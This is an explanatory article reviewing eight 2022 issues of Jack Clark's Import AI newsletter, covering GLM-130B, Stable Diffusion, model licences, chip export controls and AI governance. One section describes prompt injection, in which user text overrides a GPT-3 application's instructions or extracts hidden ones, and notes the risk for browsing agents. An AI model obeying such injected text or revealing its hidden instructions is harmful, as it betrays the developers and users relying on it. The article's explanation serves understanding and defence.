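# Import AI, July to September 2022: Stable Diffusion, GLM-130B and the chip controls

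## Import AI and its eight issues from July to September 2022

Import AI is a newsletter on artificial intelligence research and policy by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It had reached its second issue by August 8, 2016 (Clark, *Import AI*, 2016). It later moved to Substack, as Clark noted in *Import AI 320*, and has reached at least *Import AI 457*. The newsletter is nominally weekly, but Clark published eight issues, numbers 296 to 303, in the eleven weeks from July 11 to September 19, 2022.

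Each of the eight issues contains five or six items and ends with a short story. An item opens with a headline and a joking second line, then summarises a paper, a product or a piece of news, usually with quotations from the developer's paper or blog. Most items end with a comment labelled "Why this matters". A typical item, in Clark's *Import AI 299*, covers an update to Megatron, the chip company Nvidia's software for training large AI models. Nvidia said the update made training 30% faster. Clark commented that AI progress can work "like a one-way ratchet", because everyone who uses the software gets the speed-up overnight.

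The performance figures in these items mostly come from the developers, and Clark seldom tests a system himself. One exception is in *Import AI 296* (2022), where he tried a demonstration that imitated the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He asked the program whether AI companies should resurrect the dead for marketing purposes, and the answer was no.

The stories run under the title "Tech Tales", each with a list of its inspirations. The longest of the summer, in Clark's *Import AI 302*, follows an engineer at a secretive AI laboratory who comes to trust the laboratory's newest model and carries it out of the building on a USB key. Clark, himself a founder of an organisation building such technology, listed among the inspirations the tendency of these organisations to turn into cults.

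On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. His theory is that societies will build the institutions they need to stay stable when more people understand AI. It is uncertain how many people read the newsletter in 2022. Big Kid Lab's *Newsletters*, an undated reading list, reproduces the newsletter's own description, which claims "more than ten thousand experts" as readers. It also calls Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, so the description dates from 2021 or later. Some readers were in Washington, and Clark wrote in issue 302 that he would be there from September 14 to 26 and would like to meet subscribers.

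### Clark's positions and interests

According to *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026), Clark studied English literature and creative writing, reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg, joined the AI company OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Clark was policy director at OpenAI.

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), prepared for a Senate hearing on September 29, lists his positions at Anthropic and as co-chair of the AI Index, a yearly Stanford compilation of AI statistics. It also lists his seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president on matters such as American competitiveness in AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce named the committee's first 27 members on April 14, 2022, according to Hunter's *CCC Council Member David Danks Appointed* (2022). They included people from Google, Microsoft,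 Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, several universities and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Clark was therefore advising the government on AI policy while reporting on it to subscribers.

Clark's role at Anthropic matters more for what follows. His *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), for a House hearing, describes Anthropic as an AI safety and research company. It had no product on sale in the summer of 2022, and says its first commercial model came two years after its founding. When Clark assessed models that anyone could download, he was therefore a founder of a company that kept its own models private and would later compete with them. That interest would tend to favour caution about free release.

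Clark disclosed some interests but not others. An item on a Stanford competition identifies Clark as one of the organisers. Clark also disclosed working partly on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) before commenting on whether the field gets too much money. The researcher Bharath Ramsundar had argued that some of the money would do more good in American chip factories, given the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Clark replied that the two kinds of funding come from different sources, but agreed that chips needed more. The articles in the eight issues, including those on open models, never mention Anthropic.

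Clark is still at Anthropic, now as Head of Public Benefit. Clark took the job on March 11, 2026, when the company set up the Anthropic Institute under Clark's leadership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute combines three research teams, which stress-test models, study how people use AI and track its effects on the economy. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and Lake cites a Forbes estimate of $23.3 billion for Clark's fortune at that day's close. Clark has pledged 80% of the Anthropic stake to charity, but the pledge is revocable, according to the company's prospectus.

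### Terms, and who could use what in July 2022

The eight issues mostly cover two kinds of AI system. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can write, answer questions and classify documents. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Training either kind means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

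The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model, if at all, through a service it controls. It can filter requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may restrict their use. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Writers in 2022, including Clark, usually called such models "open source".

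In the Senate testimony, Clark said that training a leading model cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, so a small group of mostly private organisations was building them. Computing power was usually measured in A100s, Nvidia's leading AI training chip in mid-2022. According to Nvidia's figures for the Megatron update, 1,024 A100s could train a language model with 175 billion weights in 24 days. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that other developers compared theirs with, was that size. The A100 also matters here because of export controls, government rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence.

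In July 2022 the best-known models were closed. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, which other companies built products on, such as the search engine You.com's writing tool. According to the AI2 Incubator, OpenAI opened a test version of its text-to-image model DALL-E 2 to the public on July 20, after Midjourney, a team of eleven people, had opened a rival service. Clark noted in *Import AI 300* (2022) that DALL-E 2 filtered users' requests and that Google had not released its own text-to-image model, Imagen.

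Proprietary language models already had open alternatives. Clark described two of them as open-source replications of GPT-3: OPT, from Facebook's parent company Meta, and BLOOM, from a project led by the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone could download BLOOM, but Meta gave the weights of the largest version of OPT, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied for them. No open image model had DALL-E 2's standing until Stable Diffusion was released in August.

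### The eight issues

| Issue | Date (2022) | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| 296 | July 11 | Inverse Scaling Prize; launch of the research group Epoch; Nvidia's use of AI to design chip circuits; Facebook's translation model for 200 languages |
| 297 | July 18 | AI Audit Challenge; Ukrainian drones with AI object detection; Chinese surveillance cameras in Myanmar |
| 298 | July 25 | UK paper on AI regulation; models that imitate a particular person; an artist's case against DALL-E 2 |
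| 299 | Between July 25 and August 22 | GLM-130B, an open language model from Tsinghua University; Huawei's code-writing model; the Megatron update |
| 300 | August 22 | Stable Diffusion's release to academics; GLM-130B's licence; Google robots guided by a language model |
| 301 | September 6 | Stable Diffusion's public release; US halt to sales of top Nvidia chips to China; survey of language researchers |
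| 302 | September 12 | Google's audio model; a study of programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot; the story of the stolen model |
| 303 | September 19 | Prompt injection; political filters in a Chinese image model, and "libertarian AI", Clark's name for the way restrictions on models lead others to build models without them |

### Safety and governance outside the main stories

Several smaller items concern how little anyone could measure about these systems. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* asked for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. On many tasks larger models do predictably better, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The contest offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes, with a first deadline in late August.

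Such tasks can exist because a language model learns to predict text, not to be right. If a mistake is common in the training text, a better predictor may repeat it more faithfully. The organisers wanted examples because each would expose a gap between what people want a model to do and what training produces. Clark also thought the idea was clever because models were improving so fast that they were reaching the top of existing tests, and some bad traits, such as a potential for toxic output, grew with size too.

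Issue 296 also introduced Epoch (now Epoch AI), a new organisation that would analyse machine learning trends and build quantitative forecasts of advanced AI. Clark suggested that it might be among the groups to pull the "fire alarm" if rapid progress were imminent. Epoch was hiring at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000.

Clark helped to run the AI Audit Challenge, a competition he described in *Import AI 297*. Researchers at Stanford were offering $71,000, including two first prizes of $25,000, for tools that make it easier to audit AI systems already in use or open for download. Entries closed on October 10. Clark called the existing tools "pretty lacking and underdeveloped".

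In September 2022, Clark gave the Senate some evidence that outside audits lead to change. Some years earlier, Gender Shades, a study by independent researchers, had found harmful biases in commercial face recognition systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, then reworked its face recognition tests to report results in finer detail and to take account of who the users would be. In this case a government agency took up a test that began outside both government and industry, though one case does not show that prizes produce good auditing tools.

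The British government was meanwhile deciding how much to regulate. The headline of Clark's *Import AI 298* (2022) has the UK splitting from Europe, where the European Commission had proposed stricter rules. The UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence promised a "light-touch" framework. Existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, and would consider guidance and voluntary measures first. They would apply six common principles:

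- safe use
- technical security
- appropriate transparency
- fairness
- a legally responsible person for every system
- a route to contest decisions

Clark had some sympathy for the light-touch approach, since regulation burdens small firms more than large ones with lawyers, but found the definition of AI less convincing. The paper defined AI by how adaptable and autonomous a system is, and it counted a language model as highly autonomous because it can produce a lot of text unaided. Clark objected that most people would only call a system autonomous if it takes actions in an environment. Under the label "Things that make you go 'hmmm'", Clark also singled out the request that regulators focus on high risks "rather than hypothetical or low risks".

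Researchers disagreed about what counted as hypothetical. Clark's *Import AI 301* summarised a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. Clark reported that 36% thought AI could have catastrophic outcomes this century, such as setting off a nuclear war, and 73% thought it could bring automation with bad consequences for society. The 36% figure covers everyone who thought a catastrophe possible, however unlikely they thought it was. The sample was also small, as the organisers estimated that they had reached about 5% of the researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

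In other answers, many respondents disagreed with the field's direction. About 72% thought it paid too much attention to scale, and most doubted that larger versions of current systems could solve nearly every important problem in the field. Most expected companies to produce the most-cited research of the next decade (82%) and thought companies already had too much influence (74%). Respondents split 51 to 49 on whether current language models understand language. Clark worried that such differences would turn into something like religious faith and make it harder for the camps to talk to each other.

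The last of these items is about a security flaw called prompt injection. An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions with the user's input and passes the model a single run of text. The model can't reliably tell which part is which, so if a user writes something that reads like a new instruction, the model may follow it instead of the developer's. Clark's *Import AI 303* described people using prompt injection on GPT-3 to override an application's instructions, or to make it reveal instructions its developer had meant to keep hidden.

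Clark borrowed the programmer Simon Willison's comparison of the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. The two are closely alike, but the attacker has an advantage with a language model because it takes in commands and data together as text. Database programmers can send them separately, which removes the problem where they do it consistently. Clark expected the flaw to be difficult to fix, noting that after years of research, defences against subtly altered images that fool image recognition systems still failed some of the time.

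In the same issue, Clark reported on ACT-1, a model from the start-up Adept that could operate a web browser and carry out a property search in several steps. Such a model reads pages written by strangers, any of which may contain an injected instruction, and it can act on that instruction as well as reply to it. Agents like this are ordinary products in December 2026, but prompt injection still has no general fix. Developers train models to resist it and limit what agents may do without permission, which makes a successful attack less likely but still possible.

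## GLM-130B, an open language model from Tsinghua University

In issue 299, Clark wrote that the world's best public language model was "now Made in China", referring to GLM-130B, from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He wrote that it outperformed OPT, BLOOM and the original GPT-3. He thought this was important because of what researchers could do with the model, and because the best open model no longer came from the West. He cited GLM-130B to the Senate that September.

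The item just before it covered PanGu-Coder, a family of code-writing models from Huawei with 317 million to 2.6 billion weights. Huawei built the models about a year after OpenAI launched its own code model, Codex, and said they beat Codex on a few tests. Clark saw PanGu-Coder as another example of Chinese laboratories being "fast followers" of Western work. He added that few universities had tried to replicate such models, because they lacked the computing power and the skills.

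The term "fast follower" fits GLM-130B, which came from a university, less well. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, more than two years earlier. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models, reports that Chinese developers had built larger models in the meantime. But size was a poor guide to quality. Huawei stopped training its 207-billion-weight PanGu-α after only 40 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Tsinghua's team trained a smaller model on ten times as much text, using a different method from GPT-3's.

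### How the model learns

GLM-130B learned by filling in blanks, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting each token only from the ones before it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues describe GLM-130B's training procedure in detail in *GLM-130B* (2022).

In 30% of the training passages, the software removes short stretches of about three tokens each, until 15% of the text is gone. The model then restores each stretch one token at a time, using the text on both sides of the gap. In an example from the project's *GLM-130B* repository, a sentence about the computer scientist Andrew Ng is missing the name of his university. The sentence later mentions the Stanford AI Lab, and the model fills in "Stanford University". A model that reads only from left to right would have to predict the name before reaching the mention of the lab.

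In the other 70% of passages, the software removes everything after some point, and the model learns to produce long text by writing the rest.

Blank filling took up 95% of the training tokens. The other 5% came from 74 datasets of tasks phrased as instructions, such as answering a question or extracting facts from a passage. The team hoped this would help the model with tasks it had never seen. Those datasets are no longer a fair test of the model, so Zeng and colleagues advised users against testing it on them.

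Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which led the project, trained the model on 400 billion tokens, about half in English and half in Chinese. It put the ideal for a model this size at about 4 trillion. The team stopped because its 60 days on the machines had run out, though the model's test scores were still rising.

### Keeping the training stable

After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, a set of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. In very large models, the error can suddenly rise and stay high. More than 30 of the team's preliminary trials failed.

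Zeng and colleagues noticed that the gradients usually jumped a few steps before training collapsed. The jump usually began in the embedding layer, the first part of the model, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training, the gradients there were often several orders of magnitude larger than in other layers.

The remedy takes one line of code. If E is the embedding, the program replaces it with

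αE + (1 − α) · copy(E)

where copy(E) has the same value as E but passes no gradient back. The two parts add up to E, so the model's output stays the same. Only the first part passes a gradient back, so the gradient shrinks by the factor α. With α = 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and shrinking the gradient further helped. Meta's engineers had dealt with the same problem in OPT by skipping data and adjusting settings by hand, while BLOOM's developers had used a method that cost the model some performance.

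### Fitting the model on cheaper hardware

The team chose 130 billion weights so that the model would fit on one server. At the usual precision of 2 bytes per weight, the model needs 260 GB of memory. A server with eight 40 GB A100s has 320 GB, while a model of GPT-3's size would need 350 GB.

On August 24, 2022, after Clark's first item on the model, the team released a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size the weights should take up 65 GB, which is less than the combined 96 GB of four Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Zeng and colleagues report an actual size of 70 GB, presumably because some weights stay at full precision.

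The compression barely reduced accuracy, and the largest loss on the two main tests was 0.7 points. Generation was slower, with the four gaming cards taking about eight seconds to write 128 tokens and the A100 server about four. The same compression failed on BLOOM. Four bits allow only 16 values, and Zeng and colleagues found that the weights in some of BLOOM's layers were spread too widely for such coarse rounding.

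### How many chips?

Clark wrote that the team trained the model on "around 400 A100 GPUs" donated by a local AI start-up. Zeng and colleagues report using 96 servers with eight A100s each, which makes 768 chips, from May 6 to July 3, 2022. Ding and Xiao give a figure of 96 chips, probably because they counted each server as one chip.

A rough calculation supports the figure of 768. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so GLM-130B needed about 6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.1 × 10²³ operations. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the team reports using 32.5% of that for useful work. At that rate, 768 chips could perform 3.9 × 10²³ operations in 58 days, which leaves some room for the many hardware failures the team mentions. Four hundred chips could perform only 2.0 × 10²³, about a third less than needed.

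So the project used nearly twice as many chips as Clark reported, and a few weeks later Washington would stop Nvidia from selling that type of chip to China. In March 2022, while short of computing power, the team adapted its code to Huawei's Ascend chips and two other Chinese platforms, but it did the final training on Nvidia's. Ding and Xiao found only three models out of 26 whose developers explicitly said they had trained them without Nvidia chips.

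The start-up was Zhipu.AI, which had closer ties to the project than "donation" suggests. Both lead authors had interned there, and several Zhipu employees co-wrote the paper.

### Was it the best open model?

On the team's own tests, GLM-130B was narrowly ahead of GPT-3 in most cases:

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA (guess the last word of a passage) | 80.2 | 76.2 |
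| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), no worked examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three worked examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |

The 0.9-point lead on MMLU means little because Zeng and colleagues took GPT-3's score from an earlier publication instead of running the model themselves, and small differences in the prompt can change scores by far more than a point. The lead on LAMBADA is 4.0 points in the paper's table but 5.0 in its introduction. It seems to come from reading text in both directions, because a version of GLM-130B that read only from left to right did about as well as GPT-3.

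Among open models, GLM-130B beat BLOOM by about 13 points on both MMLU and LAMBADA. The comparison with OPT-175B was weaker because the team used Meta's published results, after its requests for access to the model had gone months without approval. Clark's ranking therefore depended partly on a model the team had been unable to test.

In November 2022, an independent Stanford study, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), ran 30 models on 16 sets of English tasks with the same prompts. GLM-130B was among the ten most accurate, but OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall. GLM-130B did relatively better when the testers altered the questions, for example by adding typos. It also had the best score of any model on a mixed set of text classification tasks, with 85.8% against 66.7% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate model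 overall.

HELM's design probably lowered GLM-130B's scores somewhat. Most prompts contained five worked examples, and on BIG-bench-lite, examples helped GLM-130B much less than GPT-3. HELM also tested only English, although half the model's training text was Chinese. On 12 Chinese tasks, the team found that GLM-130B scored well above Baidu's ERNIE Titan 3.0, a model twice its size.

Clark's headline was therefore a fair reading of the developers' results, but the first independent test did not support it. His broader point is better supported, since a Chinese university had matched the best open models from the West. He had also limited the claim to public models, and the three most accurate models in HELM were all closed or available only through a service. One was a 52-billion-weight model that Anthropic had not released.

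### The licence

Zeng and colleagues gave an ethical argument for releasing the weights. They wrote that only governments and large companies could afford to train such models, and that nothing guaranteed those organisations would do no harm. They argued that without access, outsiders could not study the harm or build defences against it. The paper also includes tests for bias and toxic output. In 2021 Clark remarked that papers from Chinese organisations typically do not discuss ethics, which Ding and Xiao cite as an example of a common Western impression. They found some discussion of ethics or governance in 12 of their 26 cases.

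To get the weights, however, applicants had to promise not to use the model for "any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity", Clark reported in issue 300. Chinese law governed the agreement, and disputes would go to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. Clark, who often wrote about the geopolitics of AI, commented that this kind of wording "just does my job for me".

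Clark did not mention the terms that would have affected most users. The GLM-130B Model Team's *GLM-130B License* allows only non-commercial research and forbids military use. The team also screened applicants. When Ding and Xiao applied in January 2023, they had to describe their backgrounds and how they planned to use the model. The team had itself waited months for access to OPT, which had a similar screening process.

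The terms for GLM-130B have not changed, and its repository still places the weights under the separate licence. Its successors' terms did change, in steps:

- **2023:** Zhipu and Tsinghua allowed free commercial use of two small chat models, ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B, for companies that registered, as Longport's *Big Model "Android Moment"* reported. The revised ChatGLM-6B Model Team's *The ChatGLM-6B License* kept the ban on military use, the national security clause and the Beijing court.
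- **2024:** Zhipu AI's licence for GLM-4 refers to "national security and unity" without naming China. This may only be a matter of translation, since the Chinese text of the ChatGLM-6B licence had not named the country either.
- **2025:** Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, as the OSAI Index records. This is a standard software licence that allows almost any use and has no security clause.

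For three years, each new licence was at least as permissive as the one before. Commercial interest is a likely reason, because companies are reluctant to build products on a model if a court in Beijing may decide how they can use it.

### Zhipu since 2022

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China, took over the GLM series and became one of the country's leading AI developers. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. Exporters therefore need a licence to send Zhipu goods or technology covered by American export rules.

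The company kept releasing competitive models after the listing. Willison (2026) described GLM-5 as a "huge" MIT-licensed model, a 1.51 TB download with 744 billion weights, nearly six times as many as GLM-130B. Even at 4 bits per weight it would need about 372 GB of memory, or sixteen of the gaming cards used for GLM-130B, which needed four. Although anyone may download GLM-5, far fewer people have the hardware to run it at home. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

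As the models improved, some restrictions came back. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), but it released a smaller version with 320 billion weights, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence. Under the full model's custom licence, described in noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company with revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review before selling access to the model. Zhipu decides the scope of that review. The revenue threshold exempts nearly all users, but the requirement would apply to the largest cloud providers.

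Zhipu opened its latest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on November 23, 2026. Other developers will get access after a safety assessment, and Zhipu plans to release the weights "responsibly", according to the business news service 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The model has more than 700 billion weights and does not surpass the leading American models, according to the technology site 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). The site expected GLM-5.5, with more than 3 trillion weights, in December. It also said Chinese developers were short of funding and computing power.

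### The gap between open and closed models

HELM also found that in 2022 the best open model was within 5 points of the best non-open model on most tasks. The gap was wider on document search and on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge, such as MMLU. The comparison may understate the gap because Liang and colleagues could not test some models, such as Google's PaLM, which they expected to be quite accurate.

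Four years later Zhipu was still trying to catch up with the leading closed models. 快科技 expected GLM-5.5 to match the top foreign models, but only in some uses.

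## Stable Diffusion and the argument over releasing weights

Tsinghua's team screened everyone who asked for GLM-130B. Stability AI, a London start-up founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, did the same with its image model Stable Diffusion, but only for twelve days. It announced access for about 1,000 researchers on August 10, 2022, according to ActuIA, and released the weights to everyone on August 22.

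In issue 300, dated August 22, Clark told readers that academics could apply for the weights and that a public release was coming soon. The public release came that same day, and Clark covered it two weeks later in issue 301. Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. LAION, a non-profit, supplied the training data. More than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The public version needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, so it ran on an ordinary gaming card.

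### How the model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training software adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, running the network once per step.

Earlier diffusion models did this directly on pixels, which was expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the best ones at 150 to 1,000 days of work for a single Nvidia V100, the A100's predecessor. Much of that effort went into detail that people can't see. Their method therefore has three parts:

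1. An encoder compresses the picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, z.
2. A network learns to remove noise from z, guided by the text.
3. A decoder turns the cleaned-up z back into a picture.

A 512 by 512 colour picture has three values per pixel, or 786,432 in all. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four values at each position, leaving 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. The compression loses some detail, but the network has far less to process at every step.

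In training, the software picks a random noise level t and adds noise ε to z, which gives z_t. It then adjusts the network to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and τ(y) is the caption y turned into numbers by a text encoder. The expression is the squared distance between the real noise and the estimate. The network uses the caption through cross-attention, which weights the caption's words by their relevance to each position in the compressed picture.

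Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the network. Stable Diffusion, the open rival to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, used a ready-made encoder, CLIP, whose weights OpenAI had published.

### What the training cost

Clark reported that the model cost less than $600,000 and that Mostaque had paid for it himself. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, Rombach's research group, lists 150,000 hours of A100 time on 256 chips. That is 586 hours per chip, or about 24 days, which fits Stability's account of a month's training. At $600,000, each chip-hour would have cost $4.

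According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, Mostaque gave the $600,000 as the market price of those same hours, so this isn't an independent check. Stability may have paid less. Clark (2023), also citing Mostaque, put the original price at around $300,000 in *Import AI 328*, which would mean about $2 an hour.

Clark overstated the hardware used to train the model. Stability had written that it trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 A100s, and he commented that this put the company among some of the largest laboratories. The training run used 256 chips, about 6% of the cluster. In a month, all 4,000 chips would have supplied 2.9 million hours, 19 times the total on the model card.

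The price also leaves out salaries, data collection and the university research behind the method, so it is the price of repeating the work with a known method.

### The licence

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the weights, allows commercial use and lets anyone alter the model and pass it on. It forbids eleven uses, including:

- breaking any law
- exploiting or harming minors
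- spreading false information in order to harm others
- defaming or harassing people
- fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- giving medical advice

Clark's summary included violence, which the licence does not name, although the model card discourages "egregious violence and gore". The licence also does not name sexual images of adults who have not consented, but those would come under the general bans on harassment and lawbreaking. Anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

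Clark called enforcement "the million dollar question". A developer can't see what people do with a file on their own computers. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer can't do that on a machine it doesn't control. A licensor could still sue, so the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin went too far in concluding that the licence lacks effective enforcement and that users can't be penalised. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) makes the more careful objection that lawyers cost money and can recover only what the violator has, which may be little more than a promise to stop. There appears to be no publicly known case of a licensor suing anyone over the forbidden uses.

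The technical safeguard was weak too. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a classifier that removes unwanted images by default, whose settings users could "readily" adjust. Stability's web service blocked sexual and violent prompts, but the downloaded version ran without restrictions.

### Libertarian AI

Clark saw the release as a natural consequence of the restrictions on Imagen and DALL-E 2. In issue 300 he called it an example of "libertarian AI", in which such restrictions give people a reason to build models without them. He added in issue 301 that if one wealthy person could pay for such a model, the controls on proprietary products would not hold the technology back.

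Clark's third case, in issue 303, was Baidu's image model ERNIE-ViLG, which would not produce pictures of Tiananmen Square. Clark pointed out that the Chinese government probably regards this filter as a safety measure, and that Western products also block certain terms. He still felt these products needed some constraint. In issue 297 he had called image models "cultures in a bottle", because each developer chooses which pictures to train on and which words to block. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained mainly on English captions, and according to its model card, its output often treats white and Western cultures as the default.

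Safety filters and censorship use the same technique, but the comparison is less convincing as a judgement of whether a filter is justified. People can reject a filter on Tiananmen, which protects a government from its citizens, and still accept one on sexual pictures of real people, which protects someone other than the user.

Mostaque's own explanation supports the argument's claim that restrictions provoke unrestricted models. He told the columnist Parmy Olson that control should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" (Taipei Times (2022)). Stability soon met the same reaction from its own users. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer (2022)) reports that some of them called it censorship when the company restricted sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2 that November. They could also keep using version 1.

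Rombach and colleagues published the method behind Stable Diffusion, with trained models, in 2021. Their stated aim was to make image generation practical for people without large computers. OpenAI had not yet announced DALL-E 2, so its filters do not explain where the model came from. Even if DALL-E 2 had had no filters, its closed access would have been reason enough for an open alternative.

Baidu's model is weak evidence for Clark's claim about "all attempts at filtering". He cited no unfiltered Chinese rival, and thought one less likely because the state punishes people who look for forbidden material. A clearer example is R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity released in February 2025. It is a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had published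 the weights.

The claim about cost has held up well for any fixed level of ability. The start-up Mosaic trained a comparable image model for $160,000 within months, and for under $50,000 by the spring of 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), quoted in a forum comment by godelski, describes a model with competitive image quality that cost $1,890 in computing to train. Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced models more than doubled each year, so a rich individual can afford to match an old model much more easily than a new one.

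In *Import AI 304*, on October 3, 2022, Clark extended the point to language models. Mosaic had estimated that training a model of GPT-3's quality would cost about $450,000, less than Stable Diffusion, and Clark expected many more open language models soon. They did spread, but the money came mostly from companies. Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023, and its largest version took about a million A100 hours to train, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion.

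Filters on closed products can't contain a capability if someone is willing and able to build an open version, but they can still prevent a lot of casual misuse, because most people use whatever is easiest. Mostaque expected 99% of users to have good intentions. If the other 1% made pictures at the same rate as everyone else, Stability's testers alone would have produced 17,000 ill-intentioned images a day. Someone who accepts Clark's argument might also conclude that governments should restrict the release of weights, since restricting products does so little.

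### Eshoo's letter and the case for openness

In a September 2022 letter reproduced by Vote Smart, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, asked the national security adviser and the White House science office to act against "unsafe" releases, using export controls if necessary. She reported that people had posted generated photos of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people. She thought users were probably also making sexual images of minors. Mostaque had told users who wanted offensive pictures to make them on their own hardware once the model was released, and had told them which chips would work.

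Eshoo supported wider access to AI and wanted a national research cloud to provide it. She objected to releasing a dual-use tool, which has both legitimate and dangerous uses, without effective safeguards. But export controls were a poor fit for the problem, because much of the misuse she described could happen within the United States. American export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has already published. Stability was in London and Rombach in Munich, although the model card lists an American data centre.

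Supporters of the release argued that a few companies should not decide who may use or study such models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, welcomed the access the release gave scientists. DeepLearning.AI, which publishes *The Batch*, ran a letter titled *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* that called Stability's release closer to "open AI" than OpenAI's. Clark, whose company kept its models private, thought the release would provide better evidence about risks and opportunities. People soon built the model into Photoshop plugins and visual effects work.

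Mostaque also told critics that fakes were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust pictures. Such distrust may reduce the harm from a false photo of a politician, which depends on someone believing it, but it does little for a person in a fake sexual image, who can be humiliated or blackmailed even when everyone knows the picture is false. Olson also objected that "democratising" AI ought to involve some form of government. Stability had consulted several thousand supporters on the chat service Discord about when to release, and nobody was in charge after that.

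In issue 304 Clark described the dispute as the start of a "culture war" between people who wanted to release models slowly through controlled services and people who wanted to publish the weights. He saw reasonable safety arguments on both sides and worried more about the money each would attract. Stability raised $101 million that month, Clark reported in *Import AI 307*.

### Would artists have minded a free model less?

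The artist and game developer David OReilly had called DALL-E 2 a scam in July, because OpenAI charged for a product built on a century of other people's work. "It would be like Google Images charging money," he said in an interview excerpted in RightsTech's *Algorithms Can Now Mimic Any Artist. Some Artists Hate It* (2022). Clark replied in issue 298 that many criticisms of AI are really about technology under capitalism. He thought people would react very differently to a model offered as a public good, with free computing power to run it.

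Stable Diffusion came close to testing this, and the result went against Clark. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over complaints that don't depend on the price. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they objected to companies training on their work without permission and to pictures made in their style.

It was not a clean test, because Stability sold access to a web version and hoped to make money. LAION is a better test, because it is a non-profit that gave its dataset away, and a German photographer still sued it. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research, so being non-commercial helped in court.

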